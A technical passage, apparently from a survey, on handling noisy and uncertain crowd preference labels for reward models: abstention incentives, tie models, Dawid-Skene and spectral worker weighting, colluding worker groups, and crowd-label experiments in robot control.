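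A skip button lowers the error rate among attempted questions partly because people skip the ones they find hard. Comparing the final labels when the same number of workers see each question is more informative. For the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew between 3 and 11 workers per question and took a majority vote. In most cases the group with the skip button produced fewer wrong labels, often half as many or fewer, even though it cast fewer votes.

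No group in the trials had a skip button with ordinary pay, so the results don't show how much the multiplying pay rule contributed. Shah and Zhou expected that moderately different amounts would have given much the same results, since each worker worked under the rule for only a handful of tasks. The instruction to mark "I'm not sure" when in doubt may also have contributed to the results.

The version with confidence levels keeps more of what workers know. In the bridge task, an answer marked "absolutely sure" multiplied the bonus by 1.5 if right and 0 if wrong, while a less confident answer multiplied it by 1.4 or 0.5. A worker therefore does best to skip when she is less than 56% sure, to give the less confident answer between 56% and 83%, and to answer "absolutely sure" above that. More confident answers were right more often, so a buyer can give less confident answers less weight instead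 of losing them.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Millionaire*, argue that when many questions are hard, skipping leaves too few labels to train on. They replace the skip button with one that shows a hint, and pay less for answers given with a hint. In their experiments on three Mechanical Turk tasks, this produced enough good labels at low cost. Hints suit factual questions, such as which bridge is in Sydney. In a preference comparison, a hint about what to look for may correct a misunderstanding of the game, but a hint about which answer is better would replace the worker's preference with the buyer's.

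### When abstention saves votes

Ding and Zhou ask how many workers a buyer must pay to get a reliable majority on one question with two possible answers. If everyone answers and the workers' mean accuracy is m, the number grows at the usual rate for majority votes,

1 / (2m − 1)².

Each vote adds 2m − 1 to the right answer's expected lead, while the random variation in n votes grows only as √n. If only workers with accuracy above T answer, fewer votes are enough. But if those workers make up a share h of the crowd, the buyer has to pay 1/h workers for every vote, because Ding and Zhou charge as much for a skip as for an answer. The number of workers then grows as

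1 / ((2T − 1)² h).

For a crowd with a mean accuracy of 60%, the first formula gives 25 as the relative number of workers needed. If 30% of the workers are above a threshold of 80%, the second formula gives 9, so abstention reduces the number needed by nearly two thirds. If instead 20% are above a threshold of 70%, it gives 31, so abstention requires a quarter more workers than letting everyone vote. For a majority that is right 95% of the time, a bell-curve approximation gives actual numbers of about 65 workers without abstention, 22 with abstention in the first case and 82 in the second.

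The two cases differ in how much the abstainers knew. Suppose the workers who answer are exactly at the accuracy threshold. If 30% of the crowd answers with 80% accuracy, the rest must average 51% for the crowd's mean to be 60%. Their votes are nearly coin tosses, so the buyer loses little without them. If 20% of the crowd answers with 70% accuracy, the rest average 57.5%. Each of their votes is weak, but there are enough of them that the abstention rule loses more than it gains by removing them.

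Abstention therefore suits a crowd with low average accuracy and a few good workers. When the mean accuracy is 60% and the threshold is 80%, abstention saves money if more than 11% of the workers answer. When the mean is already 80%, a threshold of 90% saves money only if at least 56% of them answer. Abstention would also save money in the unfavourable case above if a skip cost less than three quarters as much as an answer.

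This assumes that the workers who feel confident are also the accurate ones. If only 30% of the crowd answer and they are right 60% of the time, like everyone else, getting 25 answers requires asking about 83 workers instead of 25. Confident mistakes can even reverse a majority. Suppose ten workers compare two Enduro recordings, and four misread the dashboard and are sure of the wrong answer. The other six are right, but three of them are hesitant. The right answer wins 6–4 if everyone votes, but loses 4–3 if the hesitant workers abstain.

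Ding and Zhou assume a positive link between confidence and accuracy, and they first screen workers with at least one question whose answer is known. In simulations with a mean worker accuracy of 52%, letting workers abstain reduced the number of workers needed, most of all when accuracy varied widely between workers. The method was tested only on simulated workers, so the results can't show whether real people know when they are wrong.

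### Test questions for preferences

Shah and Zhou's rule needs questions with right answers, and many comparisons have none. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and the buyer marks A as correct. A worker who prefers B loses her whole bonus if she says so, so she does better to guess what most people would choose than to report her own preference.

One option is to test workers only on obvious pairs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) picks pairs on which a well-trained reward model is very confident, after finding that human labels agree closely with the model on such pairs. In a trial with 90 annotators on Prolific, those who answered the test questions correctly were also more accurate on the rest of the task. Obvious pairs are good for catching careless workers, but they are less useful for encouraging workers to answer "not sure", because a worker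 who realises that every test pair is obvious can guess on the close ones without risking a failed test.

Asking a worker the same question twice measures whether a preference is stable and needs no answer key, though a worker with a fixed misunderstanding would also answer consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of chatbot responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later, using a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models.

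### Dropping unsure answers or counting them as ties

Discarding doubtful pairs raises label accuracy even if workers' judgment doesn't improve. Suppose workers are right on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of close ones, and a dataset contains equal numbers of both. Label accuracy is 75%. If the buyer drops half the close pairs, it rises to 80%. Label accuracy in the 2019 Atari study was 76%, but it would have been about 73% if coin tosses had settled the pairs that the study dropped.

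Dropping "not sure" answers also discards evidence that two items are close. Imagine that 100 people compare A with B, and 24 choose A, 16 choose B and 60 see no difference. Without the undecided votes, A has 60% and the fitted reward gap is 0.41, the same as if 60 of the 100 people had chosen A and 40 had chosen B. Counting each undecided vote as half a vote for A and half for B gives A 54% and reduces the gap to 0.16.

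Counting a "not sure" answer as half a vote for each item makes sense only if the worker judged the items equal. With a single "not sure" button, these workers can't be told apart from workers who were confused. The 2017 system avoided this problem by having a separate button for each case.

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, assumes that judges can't perceive small differences. For a reward gap d and a perception threshold α,

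P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(α − d)),

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(α + d)),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In Davidson's version, from 1970, the probabilities of A winning, a tie and B winning are in the proportions

exp(d/2) : 2ν : exp(−d/2),

where ν sets how common ties are. As *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes, both models make ties more likely as the gap shrinks.

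The models disagree about what happens when a buyer drops the tied votes. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that Davidson's model splits into two separate steps, whether the judge decides at all and which way the decision goes. The decided votes then follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't split in this way. Suppose that equal items tie half the time, so that ν = 1 and α = ln 3. With unlimited votes on a pair, ordinary fitting then gives these gaps:

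| True gap | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, half votes | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper, half votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 5.05 | 3.51 |

If Davidson's model is right, dropping tied votes leaves the gaps correct, and half votes halve every gap, which keeps their proportions. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, dropping ties exaggerates the gaps and half votes shrink them. Both effects are stronger for small gaps than for large ones. Neither treatment changes the order of two items. Dropping individual "not sure" votes therefore distorts the gaps fairly mildly, as long as people are undecided because the items are close and the decided votes on close pairs stay in the data.

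Dropping whole pairs is worse, because the reward model then gets no examples of close pairs. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model translate each Chinese sentence 32 times and scored the translations automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs assigned large reward gaps to unseen tied pairs, in either direction, with a standard deviation of 13.2. With training on both kinds of pair, the standard deviation was 1.3 for a version of DPO based on Rao and Kupper's model and 2.0 for one based on Davidson's.

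The translations did not improve, however. Adding tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse. The tie-aware versions avoided that loss and performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs. Their main advantage was that they kept the model closer to its starting point. Experiments on summaries gave similar results.

The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, half votes. When Chen and colleagues gave tied pairs to ordinary DPO, they labelled the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner. Their version of Davidson's model, with ν = 1, gives the same probabilities as two independent Bradley-Terry voters who each see half the reward gap, with a tie when they disagree. Training on it is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with half votes, except that the rewards come out twice as large. The experiment shows that forcing a winner on a tied pair does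 harm, but it gives no reason to prefer Davidson's formula to half votes.

A tie model can also fit badly. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), which ranks algorithms by their results on many datasets, Davidson's tie model fitted clearly worse than simply dropping ties or splitting them. For reward models, *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from including ties and proposes a correction for the bias from ignoring them, but it had no ties labelled by people. Chen and colleagues also took their ties from automatic scores. Real "not sure" votes are messier because some come from people who were confused or in a hurry.

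### Ties in votes on chatbots

In public arenas, users compare two anonymous chatbots and often declare a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three arena datasets with about 160,000 votes in total, of which 30% to 40% were draws. They updated each chatbot's rating after every vote and used the current ratings to predict the next result. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though draws were still among the results to predict. Ignoring the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

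Tang and colleagues think draws reveal more about the question than about the chatbots. Draws were 37% more likely on questions that an AI model had rated as very easy, and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They were almost as common between chatbots with very different ratings as between close ones. This is a good reason to ignore draws when ranking chatbots, because two chatbots of unequal skill can both answer an easy question perfectly. But draws are still useful for training a reward model, which scores individual answers and should give two perfect answers the same reward, whichever chatbots wrote them. The higher rate of draws on easy and objective questions also counts against tie models that use one value of α or ν for every question.

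Wilson Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties are concentrated among pairs of chatbots with narrow margins. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues, but they measured closeness by the difference in ratings, while Lee used the split among decided votes. Lee drops ties in his main analysis and calls the result a best case, because other ways of handling them reduce the margins and increase the number of votes needed. By his formula, detecting a 60–40 split takes about 263 decided votes. If 60% of voters can't choose, as in the example above, the buyer has to ask roughly 660 people to get that many.

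Arena data also contain "both bad" votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) drops these votes and counts ordinary ties as half a win for each side. It is less clear whether to drop "both bad" votes when training a reward model. Counting them as half wins would train the model to give two equally bad responses equal rewards, as it should, but no comparison between the two can train it to make both rewards low.

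An undecided answer can also hide a usable preference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studied an AI judge that scored answers one at a time and used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. When the judge had to compare the two answers directly, it picked the better one in 78.5% of the tied pairs where a reference showed a difference. Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate implies that a label of that accuracy is worth about a third of a clean one. The judge's ties came from a coarse scale, and forced answers from people who say they are unsure may be much less accurate. At 58% accuracy, a forced answer would be worth under 3% of a clean label. A buyer can check this cheaply by asking some of the workers who press "not sure" which way they lean, and storing those answers separately from the confident ones.

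## Weighting workers by their estimated reliability

When some workers are much more accurate than others, a weighted vote can beat a plain majority. Whoever buys the labels can often estimate the weights from the votes alone, without an answer key or workers' confidence ratings.

### Log-odds weights

Suppose a worker is right with probability a, workers err independently, and clips A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. A vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is better by a / (1 − a). Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the most accurate rule gives each vote the weight ln(a / (1 − a)) and picks the clip with the larger total. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses at random gets 0. A worker who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, because a vote from someone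 who is usually wrong is evidence for the other clip.

Suppose a worker who is right 90% of the time chooses A, while two workers who are each right 60% of the time choose B. The log-odds weights total 2.20 for A and 0.81 for B, so the weighted vote picks A. The difference of 1.39 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the lone worker is right, and a majority vote is wrong, on 80% of such splits.

Over all pairs, the majority vote of these three workers is right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. Weighting helps because the workers differ in reliability. Three workers who are each right 70% of the time have the same average accuracy, but equal weights are already correct for them, so both votes are right 78% of the time.

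### The Dawid-Skene procedure

Test questions with known answers are the obvious way to measure reliability. But Zheng, Li and colleagues, in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, point out that many workers refuse unpaid qualification tests and that test questions hidden among the real ones cost money. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do without them. Their problem was errors in patients' records, where nobody knew the true response. The procedure has four steps:

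1. Guess the label of every item, usually from the share of votes for each answer.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and calculate each worker's error rate.
3. Recalculate the labels, weighting each vote by the worker's estimated reliability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Zheng and colleagues give a small example in which three workers judge whether two listings describe the same product:

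| Pair | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | different | no answer | same | same |
| 2 | same | different | different | different |
| 3 | same | different | different | different |
| 4 | different | same | different | different |
| 5 | different | same | different | different |
| 6 | different | different | same | same |

The majority vote is "different" on pairs 2 to 6 and tied on pair 1. Suppose a coin toss settles the tie as "same". Worker 1 agrees with these labels on 3 of 6 pairs, worker 2 on 3 of 5 and worker 3 on 5 of 6, which gives them log-odds weights of 0, 0.41 and 1.61. With these weights, worker 3 outvotes the other two on pair 6, and all six labels are correct.

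If the coin lands the other way, workers 1 and 3 both appear to be right on 4 of 6 pairs and get a weight of 0.69. Worker 3 is then outvoted on pair 6 by 1.10 to 0.69, and pair 1 is still tied. Dawid and Skene's method avoids the coin toss by using probabilities, so a tied pair counts half for each answer, and a 2–1 vote counts two thirds for one answer and one third for the other. Starting from these shares, one round of reweighting gets all six pairs right. The starting guess still matters in general. Each round improves the fit to the votes, but Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

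The full model gives each worker a separate error rate for each true answer, so it detects someone who always clicks the left-hand clip. This worker is right whenever the left clip is better and wrong otherwise, so their clicks carry no information and get a weight of zero.

### Too few labels per worker

Estimating a worker's reliability takes many answers from that worker. A worker who has labelled five pairs and agreed with the likely answer each time has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. Bayesian versions of the model prevent this by starting from a prior belief about workers' accuracy. For example, the buyer can credit each worker in advance with seven right answers and three wrong ones. The estimated accuracy after five right answers out of five is then 12 out of 15, or 80%.

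If a worker's true accuracy is 70%, estimating it from 20 answers gives a standard error of 10 percentage points, even with a perfect answer key. With 100 answers, the standard error is under 5 points. If workers' accuracies differ by less than the error in the estimates, the weights mostly reflect chance, and counting every worker's vote equally may be more accurate.

A weighted vote needs several labels on the same pair, but a reward model can use reliability estimates even when every pair has only one label. The correction for flipped labels can use each worker's own flip rate. Khetan and colleagues used a similar idea to learn from pictures with one label each.

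### Reading reliability from how answers co-vary

The agreement rate between two workers can't reveal how accurate either of them is. The agreement rates among three can, if the workers err independently and most of them do better than guessing. Record a vote for the left clip as +1 and one for the right as −1, and shuffle the sides so that each is better half the time. The covariance between the answers of workers i and j is then

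(2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1),

where aᵢ and aⱼ are their accuracies. Suppose workers 1 and 2 agree on 66% of pairs, workers 1 and 3 on 58%, and workers 2 and 3 on 54%. The covariances are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so worker 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two come out at 70% and 60%. Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, which is why the method has to assume that most workers beat chance.

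In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) extend this to any number of workers. They arrange the covariances in a table and calculate its leading eigenvector, the single list of numbers whose products best reproduce the table. Each worker's entry is proportional to 2a − 1 and serves as that worker's voting weight. The method needs no starting guess, so it can supply one for Dawid and Skene's procedure.

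These weights approximate log-odds weights well for workers near 50% accuracy, but they are too low for very good ones. A worker who is right 99% of the time gets a weight of 0.98, less than the total of 1.0 for five workers at 60%. With log-odds weights, the same worker would outvote eleven workers at 60%. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do poorly when one voter is far better than the rest.

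Ibrahim and colleagues report error rates for both approaches on three sets of labels from real Mechanical Turk workers. The spectral method in this comparison is a close relative of Parisi and colleagues' that assumes a single accuracy per worker:

| Task | Workers | Items | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Simple spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 762 | 19,033 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 43.0% |
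| Two species of blue bird | 39 | 108 | 21.3% | 12.0% | 27.8% |
| Whether one text implies another | 164 | 800 | 10.3% | 7.3% | 49.1% |

Dawid and Skene's procedure beat majority voting on all three, and nearly halved the errors on the birds. The simple spectral method was worse than majority voting every time. It assumes that every worker labels every item, which may explain the near-random result in the last row. All 39 workers labelled every bird photograph, so missing votes can't explain the result there. The reason may be that workers confused one species with the other more often than the reverse, which a single accuracy per worker can't represent.

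Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets from real crowds and found that none was consistently the best, so no method is a safe default. The tasks had known answers, which many preference comparisons lack.

### Joining worker reliability to the learned reward

A reward model offers another source of evidence about workers, because a label that contradicts everything the model has learned from other pairs is probably wrong. Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, build on an older model called Crowd-BT, which gives each worker a fixed accuracy. If P is the reward model's probability that A is better, a worker with accuracy a votes for A with probability

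aP + (1 − a)(1 − P).

Weighting workers by reliability uses the same correction as for a known flip rate, except that training must estimate a separate rate for each worker. Zhang and Kashima's version, Deep Crowd-BT, estimates a separate reliability for every label, using a small neural network that takes in the worker's identity, the other workers' answers on the same pair and the reward model's prediction. Training first fits the reward as if nearly all the labels were right, then alternates between updating the reward and the reliabilities.

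The experiments used four Atari games and 2,500 simulated workers. Each worker had a fixed accuracy and labelled at most 20 pairs. Accuracy averaged 70% across workers, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Up to ten workers judged each pair. A mistaken worker chose at random between the two wrong answers, one of which was often a tie. After learning the reward, Zhang and Kashima trained a policy only on recorded play. They repeated each experiment on three sets of recordings.

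Deep Crowd-BT produced the best final policies in Seaquest and Enduro. In Breakout and Beam Rider, majority labels led to similar final scores but slower learning than Deep Crowd-BT. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on all the raw labels matched Deep Crowd-BT's final score only in Beam Rider.

It's less clear that the full model's extra complexity was needed. Zhang and Kashima also tried plain Crowd-BT in two of the games. It did much worse than their full model in Seaquest but slightly better in Breakout, where they suspect the full model overfitted. A network that can set the reliability of each label separately can fit a surprising vote either by changing the reward or by lowering the vote's estimated reliability.

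The simulation couldn't test the main attraction of reliability estimates for individual labels, because the simulated workers were equally accurate on easy and hard pairs. Results on pictures labelled by real people are encouraging on this point. Ibrahim and colleagues report that a classifier trained with one table of error rates per worker reached 87.4% accuracy on the pictures from Wei and colleagues' study. COINNet, a 2024 method that also allows for unusual errors on particular pictures, reached 92.1%.

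The success in Enduro is consistent with the failure there in the 2019 Mechanical Turk study. The simulated workers erred independently, but the real ones may not have, and weighting can't correct a misunderstanding that all workers share equally.

### Crowd-PrefRL

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied Parisi and colleagues' spectral weights to simulated workers' comparisons of simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a walking four-legged robot and a running "cheetah". The workers erred more often on close pairs, made random slips on up to 20% of answers and were sometimes slightly short-sighted. Their error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%.

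Chhan and colleagues chose this range to match the 12% to 37% error rates that Brown and colleagues had reported for Mechanical Turk. But those errors remained after a vote among six workers, and the range leaves out Enduro, where the error rate was 41%. Individual workers in Brown's study were probably less accurate than the simulated ones.

The first test compared labels for the walker, using 100 random crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 workers). Spectral weighting gave more accurate labels than majority voting in about 90% of the crowds. The improvement was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points, and was larger when error rates varied more within the crowd. In nearly all crowds, the weighted labels were also more accurate than those of the best single worker.

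Chhan and colleagues then trained policies with two crowds of 15. They picked the first because weighting lowered its label error by about 4 points, the top of the usual range. For that crowd, policies trained on weighted labels earned more reward than policies trained on majority labels in all three tasks. On the walker and the four-legged robot, the weighted-label policies came close to policies trained on perfect labels. Weighting made the second crowd's labels only slightly more accurate, and the weighted-label and majority-label policies differed less.

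The contrast between the two crowds supports the claim that better labels caused the better policies. Chhan and colleagues argue that the benefit of a few points of accuracy compounds, because a better early reward leads to better behaviour, which workers then compare in the next round. However, an average crowd would probably produce a smaller gain than the first crowd did. The reported averages also leave out the two best and two worst of ten runs, which makes the results look steadier than they were. According to the abstract, policies trained on the crowd's labels usually beat those trained on any individual user's preferences, but the experiments compare individual users only by the accuracy of their labels.

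A more basic problem is that every worker has to label every pair, which is expensive. By Chowdhury and colleagues' measure, fifteen labels with a 27% error rate are worth about 3.2 clean ones if they are on different pairs, but at most one if they are all on the same pair, however good the weights are. If new pairs are easy to get, it is probably better to spread the labels across more of them. Chhan and colleagues leave sparse feedback to future work.

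### Minorities and cliques

Weighting can treat people with different preferences as unreliable workers. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 people watching a one-legged robot, of whom 11 wanted it to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. When the robot had trained only briefly, clips with more running tended to have slightly less jumping. In that case, the weights of the four fell below those of the others, with the dividing line at around zero. A negative weight reverses a person's votes, so a vote for a high jump can count as evidence against it. This treats dissenters more harshly than a majority vote, which counts their votes as cast.

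Developers can find the minority by inspecting the same weights before using them. In a crowd of 150 with a minority of 40, a standard clustering method found two groups without the number of groups being set in advance. Combining the votes within each group gave labels with error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority, low enough to train a separate reward for each. After longer training, the robot's best runs also had the highest jumps, so the two groups gave the same answers. The method could no longer separate them, but there was no conflict to resolve on those clips.

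A low weight could mean either that a worker guesses or that the worker has different preferences. Guessers agree with each other only half the time, so a group of low-weight workers who agree more often than that probably share a preference or a misunderstanding, or are colluding. Ibrahim and colleagues describe some methods that model such groups and others that filter them out as adversaries, but it is impossible to tell from the votes which treatment is right.

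A small group of workers can even decide the outcome of the vote. Parisi and colleagues analysed cartels, groups whose members all aim at the same target instead of the truth. If that target is unrelated to the truth, the spectral method follows whichever group, the honest workers or the cartel, has the larger sum of (2a − 1)². Here a is a worker's accuracy, measured against the truth for honest workers and against the cartel's target for its members. In their simulations with 100 voters, the method still produced nearly perfect labels when a fifth of the voters belonged to a cartel, while majority voting did clearly worse.

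The protection depends on the honest workers being accurate, and crowd workers may not be. Suppose 11 honest workers are right 70% of the time, and four others always choose the clip with brighter scenery, which has nothing to do with quality. The honest workers' sum is 11 × 0.16 = 1.76 and the other group's is 4. With enough pairs, the spectral method gives the four all the weight, and its labels are right 50% of the time. A majority vote of the same 15 people is right 78% of the time. If the honest workers were right 90% of the time, their sum would be 7.04 and the method would give the four no weight.

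On the same crowd, Dawid and Skene's procedure at first wrongly gives the four more weight than the honest workers, because the four agree with the first majority labels 71% of the time and the honest workers only 67%. Testing the workers on 50 pairs with known answers would expose the four, who would be right about 25 times, compared with about 35 for a typical honest worker.

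## Crowd labels checked against known rewards in robot control

The Crowd-PrefRL experiments used simulated workers to judge a simulated two-legged walker, but Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,033 real people to judge such a walker in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* Control tasks like this come with a coded reward, a formula based on things like posture and speed, so the researchers could score the crowd's labels against the formula and compare policies trained on the labels with policies trained on the formula.

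### Fifty votes per pair

The walker had to stand, walk or run. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps. In each of ten rounds during the first 190,000 steps, the team sent 200 pairs of clips to the crowd. Fifty people judged each pair and chose one clip, a tie or "cannot tell". The team kept the most common answer, dropped pairs where "cannot tell" won (at most 27 per round) and used 100 of the remaining pairs to train the first policy's reward model. A second policy learned from a synthetic labeller that always picked the clip with more coded reward, and a third trained directly on the coded reward.

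The crowd gave about 280,000 answers to produce 3,000 training labels, far more than a practical project would buy. That many votes should remove most random error. If each person is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote of fifty people is right on about 90% of pairs. Most of the remaining disagreement with the formula should therefore come from ties, from pairs too similar to tell apart, or from people judging by something other than the formula.

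In the first round, the policies had only explored without a task, so people judged the same 200 pairs for standing, walking and running. Each policy then trained for another 20,000 steps. The scores below are fractions of what the policy trained on the coded reward earned:

| Task | Crowd labels matching the formula | Policy score, crowd labels | Policy score, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
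| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The crowd's labels led to better policies than the synthetic labeller's in all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. Early clips show a walker moving more or less at random. The crowd often called two such clips a tie, whereas the synthetic labeller always picked one, however small the difference in reward. The match rates also understate the crowd's accuracy, because every tie counts as a mismatch. For example, if a fifth of the crowd's labels for running were ties, the crowd would have been right on 73% of the pairs where it picked a clip.

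The study also concludes that labels don't need to match the formula closely to produce similar policies, and its main example is running. But a score of 1.01 so early in training is weak evidence, because the policy trained on the coded reward had probably learned little about running by then, so it was easy to match.

### Better early, worse later

Crowd and synthetic labels produced similar policies until labelling stopped at step 190,000. After that, the policies trained on synthetic labels pulled ahead:

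| Task | Crowd, before step 190,000 | Synthetic, before | Crowd, after | Synthetic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Both reward models stayed frozen from then on. A policy can exploit the flaws of a frozen reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues found on Atari, but here the synthetic labeller's reward stayed much more reliable than the crowd's. The crowd's labels must have described good behaviour less precisely.

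Agreement within the crowd, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Metcalf and colleagues argue that people struggle to guide a policy that is already close to its target, but also that the rising agreement suggests the comparisons became easier. These interpretations are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if people increasingly agreed on something that the formula doesn't measure.

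Gait is one possible explanation. The coded rewards for walking and running depend on forward speed, whereas the crowd had to pick the better example of walking or running. The policy that learned to "walk" from the crowd's labels ran, with both feet off the ground at times. The study reports no reasons for people's choices, so this explanation is a guess.

Keeping only the pairs with the most agreement did not help overall. In a test on the first round's labels, the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave scores of 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for randomly chosen pairs. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement did worst in every task. Selecting for high agreement probably keeps the obvious pairs and leaves the reward model few close ones to learn from.

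### Crowd labels for thirty tasks

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a labelling platform and used it to collect crowd feedback on 30 tasks, covering about 15 million time steps of recorded behaviour. For comparisons, workers watched two clips and picked the better one or called them equal. The team then filtered the data in two rounds to reduce noisy labels. Policies trained on the recordings with the learned rewards performed competitively with policies trained on carefully designed rewards. In a separate test, where people labelled new clips during training, the team used 200 answers to teach a walker continuous front flips, for which a suitable reward is hard to write by hand.

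A policy trained only on recordings can perform well even if the labels were poor. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a policy trained on recordings of expert behaviour largely imitates the expert, and the reward has little effect. They therefore also train a policy with every reward set to zero, to measure how well a policy can perform from the recordings alone.

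Zhou and Biyik used the Uni-RLHF crowd labels to test active learning, which selects the pairs expected to be most informative. They compared five methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty. With synthetic labels, of which roughly 5% to 15% were wrong, active learning clearly beat random selection for three of the five methods. With the crowd labels, it didn't clearly beat random selection for any of them, and no method predicted unseen labels well.

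Their explanation is that crowd labels mix the preferences of different people, which a single reward can't fit. Ordinary mistakes could have much the same effect, particularly as the standard set-up gave each method only 68 labels. The test labels also came from the crowd, which limits how well any model can score. If every pair has a clear answer but 20% of the test labels are randomly reversed, the best possible average log-likelihood is −0.50, not far above the −0.69 that a model gets by giving every answer a probability of one half. A low score could therefore be due to the learned reward or to the test labels.

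### When most labels contradict the reward

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found that human labels for Adroit Pen, a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, contradicted the coded reward 60% of the time for clips of human demonstrations (pen-human) and 55% of the time for clips of a program that imitates demonstrations (pen-cloned). The labels came from an earlier project, Preference Transformer, not from Uni-RLHF. Yuan and colleagues describe that project's labels as small batches of expert feedback, so these rates are not evidence about crowd workers.

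Random error alone can't push the expected rate above 50%, so a true rate above that has a systematic cause. The labellers may have judged something else, such as how smoothly the hand moved, or someone may have stored the labels the wrong way round. The reward may also be a poor reference, because rewards in this task are sparse and two clips that look different may earn almost the same.

However, the labelled set contains only 100 pairs. Random answers would contradict the reward on at least 55 of them about 18% of the time, and on at least 60 about 3% of the time. The pen-cloned labels are therefore consistent with guessing, while the pen-human labels give moderate evidence of a systematic cause.

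Two of the three methods the paper tested on these labels still produced fairly good policies. On pen-human they scored 76.3 and 70.2, while the third scored 4.5. The labels match the reward no more often than guesses do, so they are unlikely to explain the high scores. The two methods more plausibly did well by imitating the recordings.

To test the effect of such noise, the paper corrupted synthetic labels for a four-legged robot. Performance fell as the noise rate approached 50%, and the paper's own method lost much of its lead over a rival method. The paper concludes that label quality is the main limit on its Adroit results, but the test is only loosely comparable because it used a different robot and its noise turned some preferences into ties instead of reversing them. If both changes were equally likely, a noise rate of 50% would leave half the preferences correct, a quarter reversed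 and a quarter tied. With two correct preferences for every wrong one, those labels would still be far more informative than labels that contradict the reward 55% or 60% of the time.

### How programs imitate human labellers

Human labels are too slow and expensive for testing every new algorithm, so most research on wrong labels uses synthetic labellers. Lee and colleagues built all the labellers in B-Pref from one procedure:

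1. Skip the pair if neither clip earns more than a set amount of reward.
2. Declare a tie if the two totals differ by less than a set amount.
3. Otherwise, choose clip A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the reward gap between the clips.
4. Reverse the choice with probability ε.

The constant β sets how consistent the labeller is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, at β = 1 it follows the Bradley-Terry model, and as β approaches infinity it always picks the clip with more reward. When the short-sighted labeller calculates d for 50-step clips, the first step counts 0.6% as much as the last.

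Each labeller in the benchmark differs from a perfect one in a single way, so the tests isolate the effect of each difference. Lee and colleagues ran two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from labellers that skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly with labellers that gave wrong answers, including one that reversed just 10% of its answers.

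### How RIME filters suspect labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to withstand such reversals. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. If the reward model assigns a label a very low probability, the label is therefore probably wrong.

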